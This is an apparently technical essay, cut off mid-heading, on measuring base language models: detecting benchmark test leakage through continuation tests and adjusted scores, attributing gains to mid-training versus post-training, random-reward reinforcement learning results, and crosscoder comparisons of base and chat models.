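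A researcher who can't fine-tune the models can measure their bits per byte on text written after both models' data was collected. This requires no answer format, and among base models it predicted the ranking after fine-tuning fairly well. It can't show which model is better at a particular task. A small difference on one kind of text may also reflect only how much similar text each model was trained on, so the measurement should cover several kinds.

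## Checking whether a base model has memorised the test

Giving every model the same practice corrects for unequal training on the test task, but not for test leakage, the presence of a benchmark's own items in the training data. If a base model has memorised the solution to one programming problem, fine-tuning it and the other models on thousands of other problems will make them all familiar with the format, but the first model may still reproduce the memorised solution. The tester has to find and discount the leaked items, or use items the model can't have seen. Equal practice is still needed with new items, because a new test in a familiar format favours the model with more practice in that format.

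*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, looks for leaked items in four recent base models. It also uses examples from chat models working as coding agents to show how evidence of leakage differs from evidence of practice. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 83.8% of the time with the original tasks and 68.0% with versions that had altered requirements or starting code. The drop is consistent with heavy practice on similar tasks, but doesn't show that the model trained on these ones. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for another task, harmonising music in the style of a Bach chorale, it gave four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check but the task never mentions. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so this example alone is weak evidence of leakage. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's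 work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

### Letting the model write past its answer

In a few-shot test, the software normally stops a base model at the end of its answer. If allowed to continue, the model will usually write another question in the same format. The continuation test checks whether that question is invented or comes from the benchmark's test set. Older tests supplied the first half of a question and checked whether the model could finish it, which is sometimes possible by guessing. The continuation test's prompt contains no part of the next question, so a complete match is much less likely to be a guess.

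The researchers ran this test on 20 benchmarks. They disabled every stopping rule except the output limit and compared what the models wrote with the same test set, leaving out the current question and the solved examples. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the whole question, all its options or its accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Differences in capital letters and spacing didn't matter, but a paraphrase didn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, the model had to reproduce the problem statement and the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program didn't count.

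When given one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next four in test-set order, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. In a run on OpenBookQA, an elementary science test, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test set completely. The table shows the share of each test set that the models reproduced.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) |
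|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE's result shows that a checkpoint from before mid-training can still have memorised most of a test, so choosing a base model by its training stage doesn't rule out memorisation. IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, a Chinese news report on the model's release in November 2026, describes the checkpoint as the end of pretraining, with no mid-training or post-training. Baidu offered it as a common starting point for fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning research, and compared its benchmark scores with those of the same three rivals.

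### Taking the leaked items out of the score

To estimate how much a score depends on leaked items, the researchers mark every one of them wrong and keep the total number of items the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

S_adjusted = (100/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ)

N is the number of items in the test, sᵢ is the model's ordinary score on item i (between 0 and 1), and ℓᵢ is 1 if the model reproduced item i in the continuation test and 0 if it didn't.

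ERNIE originally scored 100 on HumanEval, with full marks on all 164 problems. It had reproduced 158 of them, and counting only the other six lowers its score to 100 × 6/164, or 3.66. The next table gives the averages over all 20 benchmarks. Its last column uses a looser rule, which counts an item as leaked even if the model reproduced only the question.

| Base model | Original average | Adjusted, strict match | Adjusted, question alone |
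|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last under either rule. HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K account for about three quarters of its loss under strict matching, and HumanEval alone accounts for a similar share of MiMo's.

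An adjusted score of 3.66 doesn't mean that ERNIE can solve only 4% of HumanEval. Zero credit penalises a model for every leaked problem, including those it could have solved unaided. An alternative is to drop the leaked items and score the model on the remainder:

S_remaining = 100 · Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 − ℓᵢ)

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants leaderboards to publish a second score of this kind whenever a cleaner subset of the test exists. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives enough detail to calculate this score for ERNIE, and the results are more mixed. On GPQA, the model answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly but only 50% of the others. Its three rivals scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so leakage probably explains ERNIE's original eight-point lead. On OpenBookQA, it answered about 99% of the leaked questions and 97% of the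 others correctly, a gap of only about two points.

Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, ERNIE scores about 84 on the items it did not reproduce, and the other models score between 78 and 80, so ERNIE would still rank first. The reversal in the ranking therefore depends on giving zero credit for reproduced items, and the study's heading "Remove the Leaked Examples, and the Lead Disappears" is too strong.

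The score on the remaining items is also flawed, because a model that can recite 158 of 164 problems has very likely trained on the other six, and six would be too few to judge it by anyway. Neither formula recovers the score ERNIE would have had without the leak. Finding that score would require testing ERNIE on new problems of the same difficulty.

### Missed leaks and false matches

The strict rule misses a good deal of memorisation. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more tests for each program and reference solutions that can differ from the originals. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem statements, but only 6.1% of the items counted as leaked, because the rule also requires the model to reproduce HumanEval+'s own solution. Its adjusted score therefore fell only from 84.76 to 78.66. But a model could still answer from memory if it had memorised a different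 working solution. The question-only figures are therefore worth checking too, although they can include short questions that also appear outside the test.

Neither rule catches paraphrases, translations, or anything the model learned but cannot recite. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 50 papers on detecting leaked data. The studies it cites found that a model usually has to be trained on a text repeatedly before it can reproduce it word for word, and that larger models and longer prompts make recall more likely. DeepSeek's zero on OpenBookQA therefore means that this test found no leak, but the training data may still contain some of the questions.

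False matches are less common but easy to demonstrate. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence says that Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so somebody "always got the easier cases", and the other replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that sees one sentence can write the other by changing that word. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, and the researchers warn readers not to treat these matches as leakage. However, they still counted the matches in the adjusted averages, which lowers each model's average by about half a point. That is more than a third of the small drops reported for DeepSeek and Hy3.

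DROP, a reading test, may have a similar problem. It often has several questions about one passage, and the passage is already in the prompt. A model could copy the passage and then generate an obvious question, such as how many field goals a team scored. Match rates on DROP ranged from 1.9% to 3.3%, with ERNIE the lowest, which would be unexpected if leakage were the main cause.

These errors affect the small percentages far more than the large ones. A model couldn't plausibly guess 158 Python problems with their exact solutions, or reproduce a spelling mistake from the original by chance. Still, the results come from one team, and no one else seems to have replicated them. Baidu doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Repeating the test should be fairly simple for a group with enough hardware, because all four models are public and the study includes its prompts and settings. It would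 also help to run the test on a benchmark written after the models' release, where any matches would have to be false and their rate would show how many to expect by chance.

### Checks that don't need recitation

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items, but few developers allow it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Four developers had released their training data, and five others, including Alibaba for Qwen2, had published meaningful figures on how much their training data overlapped with the tests. For the other 21 models, outsiders had to rely on the models' behaviour.

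Many methods assume that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Fu and colleagues tried several of them on datasets known to be in models' pretraining data and found that the methods did little better than random guessing. An easy or conventional sentence gets a high probability whether or not the model has seen it.

*Training on the benchmark is not all you need* uses a better comparison for multiple-choice tests. The order of the options doesn't affect the meaning of a question, so a model that has never seen the question should give every order a roughly similar probability. The tester puts the options in different orders (four options can be arranged in 24 ways) and calculates the log probability of each version. If one version is far more probable than all the others, the model has probably trained on the question in that form. This can detect an item that the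 model would never recite unprompted. It also works if the developer shuffled the options before training, because the tester checks every order, not only the published one. It doesn't work for programming problems, which have no options to reorder.

A tester can also compare a model's scores on old and new test items. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten Codeforces programming problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. The two sets need to be equally hard, or the tester could mistake a difference in difficulty for leakage.

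Private tests remove the need to search for leaks. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that a widely used index of chat models now gives 60% of its weight to private test sets or hidden answers. Private tests are practical for open base models because a tester can run the models on local hardware. When a model is behind a company's interface, every test question goes to the company, which may store it and later train on it.

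### How question-answer collections carry test items in

A published benchmark is itself a collection of questions with good answers, so it looks like exactly what a developer wants when gathering instruction data. Test items can enter such a collection in several ways:

- Someone recasts an academic dataset as instructions and includes its test questions along with its training questions.
- A developer combines several public collections, one of which already contains a copy of the test under another name.
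- A chat model that has memorised the test writes synthetic questions, and some of them are test items or close variants.
- A rephrasing step rewrites a leaked item, after which a filter that looks for exact matches no longer catches it.

Even careful developers can train on contaminated data, as happened with Flan in OLMo 3's mid-training mix. The same popular datasets also appear in many collections, so a model can train on the same examples repeatedly, and this repetition produces word-for-word recall.

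But test items can also enter pretraining data without any instruction data, because benchmarks are public on GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawls and code collections can pick them up. ERNIE's pretraining data included synthetic question-answer text based on long documents, as well as code repositories, which could contain copies of HumanEval. ERNIE recites items in test-set order, which suggests that it trained on documents that listed them in that order, as the benchmark's own files do. An instruction collection would more often be shuffled, though a developer could have packed consecutive items into one training document.

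*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* therefore doesn't show that instruction data itself causes leakage. Its four models come from four companies and differ in size, architecture and data. The researchers could not inspect the training sets, and they did not measure how much instruction data each model was trained on. DeepSeek's model may have trained on as much of it as ERNIE did, with better filtering. Separating the effect of instruction data from that of poor filtering would require pretraining three similar models: one without instruction data, one with instruction data from which all test items had been removed, and one with the test items left in. If only the third reproduced the test, poor filtering would be the cause. The second could still score higher than the first, but that would be the effect of practice.

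If a base model has memorised a test's answers, later reinforcement learning may raise its score merely by making it more likely to produce them. Researchers have raised this concern about Qwen2.5 and MATH-500.

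## Measuring what post-training adds

The usual estimate of what post-training adds is the chat model's score minus the base model's. Memorised answers, instruction data in pretraining and the wording of the prompt can all distort this estimate. All three became an issue in 2025, when researchers found that reinforcement learning with random rewards seemed to make Qwen2.5 models much better at mathematics.

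### One final score and two different gains

Suppose two developers train similar models and give them the same post-training. Developer A adds no instruction data to pretraining, and A's base model scores 40 on a test. Developer B adds some during mid-training, and B's base model scores 60. After post-training, both models score 70. Subtracting the base score from the final score gives a gain of 30 points for A's model but only 10 for B's, although the post-training method and the final score are the same.

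An obvious correction is to calculate the share of the remaining errors that post-training removes:

share of errors removed = (final score − base score) / (100 − base score)

For A this is 30/60, or 50%, and for B it is 10/40, or 25%, so A's figure is still twice B's. The formula adjusts for a different problem, that points are often harder to gain near the top of a scale. It still treats the base score as the point where assistant training began, which is wrong for B's model. The two methods would look equal only if B's chat model scored 80, which would make it better than A's.

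Four scores describe the situation properly:

| Instruction data in mid-training | Score before post-training | Score after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| No | 40 | 70 |
| Yes | 60 | 70 |

Post-training adds 30 points to the model without instruction data and 10 to the model with it. Instruction data adds 20 points before post-training, but the two models score the same afterwards. The separate effects of instruction data and post-training sum to 50 points, but together they add only 30, so either could have supplied the same 20 points. Crediting those 20 points to mid-training because it came first is a convention, and researchers who follow it should say so.

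DeepSeek reported in its January 2024 technical report on the DeepSeek LLM models that adding instruction data during the last tenth of pretraining raised the base model's benchmark scores. But the final model was about as good as one that received the same data during fine-tuning instead. Moving the data earlier therefore reduced the apparent gain from post-training, with little effect on the finished model's performance. This result comes from one developer and predates the common use of long worked solutions in mid-training, so it may not hold for newer models.

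### Base models that answer best without a template

The apparent gain also depends on how the tester prompts the base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared four prompts for Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. They were the question alone, Qwen's own chat template, a prompt with four solved examples, and the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. R1-Zero is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, and the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 alone.

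| Prompt | Average, 1.5 billion weights | Average, 7 billion weights | MATH-500, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% | 69.0% |

Qwen's developers had used question-answer data from a chat model in pretraining. The researchers suspected that the developers had simply joined each question to its answer, which would teach a model to answer questions without a chat template. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this, but the OLMo 3 team did much the same when it removed the chat template from its instruction data.

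If reinforcement learning brings the larger model to 70% on MATH-500, the measured gain is 70 points when the baseline uses the R1 template, about 19 with Qwen's template, and one with the bare question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that an unsuitable template can initially destroy a model's reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds. A researcher who tests the base model only with that template will mistake the recovered ability for new ability.

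Giving every model the bare question would be no fairer, because many base models do badly without examples. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral base models on instructions and compared them with the originals across a range of tasks. Without examples, the base models performed close to chance. With examples, their performance on each task correlated significantly with that of the fine-tuned models. Few-shot prompting is therefore a much better baseline for these models, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score is 14 points lower with it than with the bare question. The researchers did not treat the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' scores as the effect of fine-tuning on ability, because a few examples in a prompt are far less practice than thousands in training.

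### Rewards assigned at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. They used GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response i receives a reward Rᵢ. GRPO then calculates

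Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Normally, a response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the random condition, each response got a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 points with random rewards. It gained 24.1 points when the researchers rewarded wrong answers, by choosing questions the model usually got wrong and rewarding only its most common wrong answer. Changing the probability of a random reward to 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 produced similar gains at different speeds. When no response earned a reward, the model did not change, as the formula implies.

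The Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct rewards. Anyone who tested a new training method only on Qwen2.5 could therefore have credited the method with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.

Much of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B disappears with a better baseline. Shao and colleagues tested it with its default prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that an unrelated prompt improved its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. Putting these results beside the bare-question score gives the following comparison:

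| Condition | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default prompt, no training | 49.4% |
| Unrelated prompt, no training | about 69% |
| Question alone, no training | 69.0% |
| Default prompt, after random rewards | 70.8% |
| Default prompt, after correct rewards | 78.5% |

Compared with the score on the bare question, training with random rewards added about two points and training with correct rewards added about nine. The figures come from separate studies, and a score near 70% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the two-point gain may be noise.

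*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison within one study and also found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the template. The chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already learned the template in post-training, gained little from the same reinforcement learning. But this adaptation doesn't explain how a model can learn anything useful from random rewards, or why Llama didn't benefit in the same way.

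### Four explanations of the random-reward gains

#### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to test leakage. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with Llama's 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. Guessing how the questions end is unlikely, on its own, to explain such a large difference between the two models on MATH-500.

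Wu and colleagues then generated five-step and ten-step arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so the model couldn't have seen them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, with slight gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by bringing out memorised answers.

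The leakage on MATH-500 is well established, but the second experiment is weaker evidence that leakage caused the gains. Its long calculations with decimal answers are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways. The model may have learned methods for competition problems that don't help with multiplying awkward fractions. A closer comparison would use new problems of the same kinds and difficulty as those in MATH-500. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' data was collected, is closer to this. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, training with rewards other than correct ones changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 competition. This fits the leakage explanation, although each competition has only 30 questions and the 2025 set may also have been harder for the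 model.

#### Habits that training strengthens

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with any of the spurious rewards, about 90% or more of the answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%. The switch to code alone can therefore explain at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained.

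The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the strengthening of habits to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the model. For each token, let r be its new probability divided by its old one. GRPO stops pushing the probability up once r exceeds 1 + ε, and stops pushing it down once r falls below 1 − ε. Between these limits, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel on average. Beyond either limit, only the push back towards the old probability remains.

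In an example from Wu and colleagues with ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so training can push it back from either side. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so training can only push it back from the lower limit and the average push is upwards. Training with random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already does with confidence. This mechanism is compatible with leakage, because the model already assigns a high probability to the tokens of a memorised answer.

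#### The strength of the model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping is too weak to account for the gains. They say random rewards do damage when they reinforce wrong answers, and a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers to reinforce. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. They dispute the leakage explanation by pointing out that their training datasets don't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This shows at most that the training questions were new to the model, and doesn't answer the finding that the model had memorised the test questions.

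#### The state of the checkpoint

The most informative experiments on instruction data use successive checkpoints of one model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to pretraining and mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. OLMo 2's main pretraining data is mostly web text, while its mid-training data is selected and more task-focused.

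Near the start of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. The last checkpoint before mid-training solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards by only 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Since the problems were new, memorised answers can't explain this gain.

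However, the result was unstable. Four of the eight runs with random rewards reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others scored much lower. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues found no benefit in the released OLMo 2 model.

Mao and colleagues also trained the checkpoints from just before and just after the start of mid-training on identical sets of saved responses with identical random rewards. Trained on responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. Trained on the later checkpoint's responses, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Something about the later checkpoint made the same training more effective, and the strength explanation can't attribute this to the number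 of wrong answers rewarded by chance, because both checkpoints trained on the same ones.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer in a given format. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model could not have learned to solve problems from random tokens, so it probably learned to use existing skills more reliably when given that instruction. The 68.5% overstates the typical effect, because choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

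| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to the template | Little gain over the best prompt without training | Random rewards brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B close to its bare-question score | Why Llama did not benefit in the same way |
| Memorised test questions | Gains on leaked questions but not on new ones | Small or unstable gains on AIME 2025 and random arithmetic | OLMo 2's gains on new word problems |
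| Clipping that strengthens habits | Gains only where the model's favoured habits work well | Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code more often as it improved | Whether the effect of clipping is large enough |
| Strength of the model | Gains in any sufficiently accurate model, including on new questions | Gains outside the Qwen family | Different results from identical responses and rewards |
| State of the checkpoint | Different gains from identical training | The two OLMo 2 checkpoints | Why nearby mid-training checkpoints gain or lose |

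*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, memorised questions and adaptation to the template together seem to explain most of the gain. They don't explain the OLMo 2 results, where mid-training apparently left the model with abilities that a little further training could bring out. That mid-training changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether instruction data was responsible.

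### Reinforcement learning after known pretraining data

When researchers pretrain the models themselves, they know which instruction data went in. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on mathematical documents and three collections of problems with solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM are short Python programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 include code in a different style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. They joined each problem to its solution without a chat template. Because each collection has a recognisable format, they could tell which one a model's answer resembled.

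They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training questions, rewarding correct answers. Each model quickly began to write nearly all its answers in one format. A small model pretrained on all three collections switched to TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. At the same time, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly. A model with 1 billion weights, trained on the same data, switched to prose instead.

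Reinforcement learning usually made the model settle on the format in which the base model was most accurate, but not always. One small model was pretrained on TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1. It initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but during reinforcement learning it switched to TinyGSM, the more accurate format. With eight passes, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with a lower score. The result of comparing two reinforcement-learning methods could therefore depend on how often one dataset appeared in pretraining.

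*Echo Chamber* also shows that instruction data doesn't always reduce the apparent gain from post-training. Among models pretrained on one, two, four or eight passes of TinyGSM, the one with eight passes had the highest final accuracy and also gained the most from reinforcement learning. The instruction data gave reinforcement learning more good solutions to strengthen, whereas in the example of developers A and B it produced improvements that post-training would otherwise have produced. Because instruction data can raise or lower the apparent gain, adding a fixed number of points to a published gain can't correct for it.

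Whether reinforcement learning merely strengthens existing abilities depends partly on what pretraining covered. To study this, researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@128 unchanged, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems the model could already solve sometimes. A rise in pass@128 suggests that the model can now solve problems it could almost never solve before.

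In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million weights on generated problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems it raised pass@128 too, provided the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had mastered. The researchers think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

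They also varied how often a certain setting for the problems, such as a school or a zoo, appeared in pretraining. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to that setting, even for the longest problems, when the setting made up 1% of the data, but not when it made up 0.1% or none. A small amount of task data that would barely affect the base model's score may therefore determine whether post-training works.

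Finally, they added a mid-training stage, which used ordinary next-token prediction on problems similar to those in the reinforcement-learning stage. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. DeepSeek's 2024 finding that earlier data made no difference to the final model is therefore not a general rule. The models here were tiny and trained on one kind of synthetic problem, so the 10.8% figure is weak evidence of the size of the effect in a commercial model.

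### Base and chat models with twenty attempts

A base model can even outscore its own chat version. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) used pass@20 to test 16 models from five families, with between 600 million and a trillion weights. On GSM8K without solved examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 90.8%, almost 33 points above the chat version. With eight examples, the base version scored 95.4% and the chat version 91.5%. The chat model could evidently still do arithmetic, since its score rose so much with examples. Its low score without them probably reflects the prompt or the form of its answers.

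The choice of scoring software also affected the measured gap between base and chat versions. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than the chat version with the usual grader, but only 0.8 points higher with a grader better at recognising equivalent mathematical expressions. For Kimi K2, changing the grader reversed the order, though by less than a point. Post-training did clearly improve some small models, such as the 3-billion-weight Llama model, which went from 29.0% to 67.2% on MATH-500.

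The researchers also sampled the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they started answers from several of the most probable first tokens and continued each one with greedy decoding. For chat models, they used ordinary repeated sampling. The first method guarantees different openings, which helps when only one of 20 attempts has to be right. The researchers make no causal claims about instruction tuning and leave a comparison using the same sampling method to future work. Their results show that large base models can often find a correct answer in 20 attempts. But an assistant normally gets one attempt, and post-training may help most by making the first answer more reliable, which pass@20 largely doesn't measure.

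### Crediting each stage

The following protocol addresses the problems found in these studies. Someone with a small budget can shorten it, but should then make a narrower claim.

1. Test at least three model families with different pretraining data, including one whose data is public. If a method works only on Qwen, the finding is about Qwen until someone explains the difference.

2. Obtain a checkpoint from before mid-training, the released base model, and the chat model after each stage of post-training. If the developer has not released the earliest checkpoint, the researcher can report what post-training added to the released base model but not what assistant training added in total.

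3. Find the best prompt for each checkpoint. The candidates should include the bare question, solved examples, plain speaker labels and the model's own chat template. The researcher chooses among them on practice questions and fixes the choice before running the test. Every checkpoint gets the same number of candidates, since a longer search can raise a score by itself.

4. Write or generate new test items after all the models' data cutoffs, and match them to the old benchmark in topic and difficulty. A gain that appears only on the old items suggests memorisation. Training every checkpoint on the task before testing it also helps to correct for unequal practice.

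5. Repeat the reinforcement learning with random rewards. Any improvement in this control didn't require knowing which answers were correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones.

6. Run each training method with several random seeds and report every run. With OLMo 2 and random rewards, a researcher who trained only once could have found either a spectacular gain or almost none.

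7. Use the same sampling method and grader for all checkpoints, and report both pass@1 and pass@k. The first measures reliability, and the second helps to show whether the model can solve anything new.

8. Where possible, apply the same post-training to the checkpoint from before mid-training. Its final score shows how much mid-training contributed to the finished model, which the scores of successive stages can't show.

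The results for one model might look like this invented example, which extends the case of developer B:

| Checkpoint | Default prompt | Best prompt | Gain with best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 22 | 40 | none |
| Released base model | 35 | 60 | 20 over the previous stage |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66 | 66 | 6 over the previous stage |
| After reinforcement learning | 70 | 70 | 4 over the previous stage |
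| Before mid-training, then the same post-training | 70 | 70 | 30 over the first checkpoint |

A paper that compared only the released base model and the finished chat model with the default prompt would report a gain of 35 points. With the best prompt, the gain is 10 points. Someone deciding whether this base model is worth post-training should use the 10-point figure, while someone studying how much the post-training method can teach a model should use the 30-point figure.

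## Comparing the internals of a base model and its chat version

Model diffing compares the activations of two checkpoints to look for internal changes that test scores can't show. Post-training uses far less compute than pretraining, so researchers hope it makes few enough changes to study. The usual tool, the crosscoder, had a flaw that made many features of the base model look new in the chat model. Researchers have largely fixed this flaw, but if the base model already has an assistant-like feature, even a perfect crosscoder can't show where that feature came from.

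### One dictionary for two models

A single activation number rarely corresponds to a single concept, because a layer represents many more concepts than it has numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and describes any activation as a sum of a few of them. Two separately trained autoencoders would learn two different dictionaries, which are hard to compare. The crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models:

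1. The researcher runs the same text through the base model and the chat model and records their activations, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer.
2. An encoder reads both sets of activations and gives each feature j a strength fⱼ, which is zero for most features on any one token.
3. A decoder rebuilds both models' activations from the same strengths, but uses a different direction d for each model (b is a constant):

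h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ,base + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ,chat + b_chat

4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the reconstructions accurate while using few features at a time.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction has no use, and its length should shrink to zero. The length of a direction is its norm, written ‖d‖, and the relative norm compares the two:

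Δⱼ = ½ · [1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖)]

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A feature with norm 2 in both models has Δ = 0.5, and one with norm 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model has Δ = 0.975.

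The relative norm compares only the lengths of the two directions, which may point different ways. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Many features classed as shared by their norms had nearly unrelated directions in the two models, and some had opposite directions. Base and chat versions of one model are much more alike, but checking the angle between the directions is still worthwhile before calling a feature shared.

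### Features that only look new

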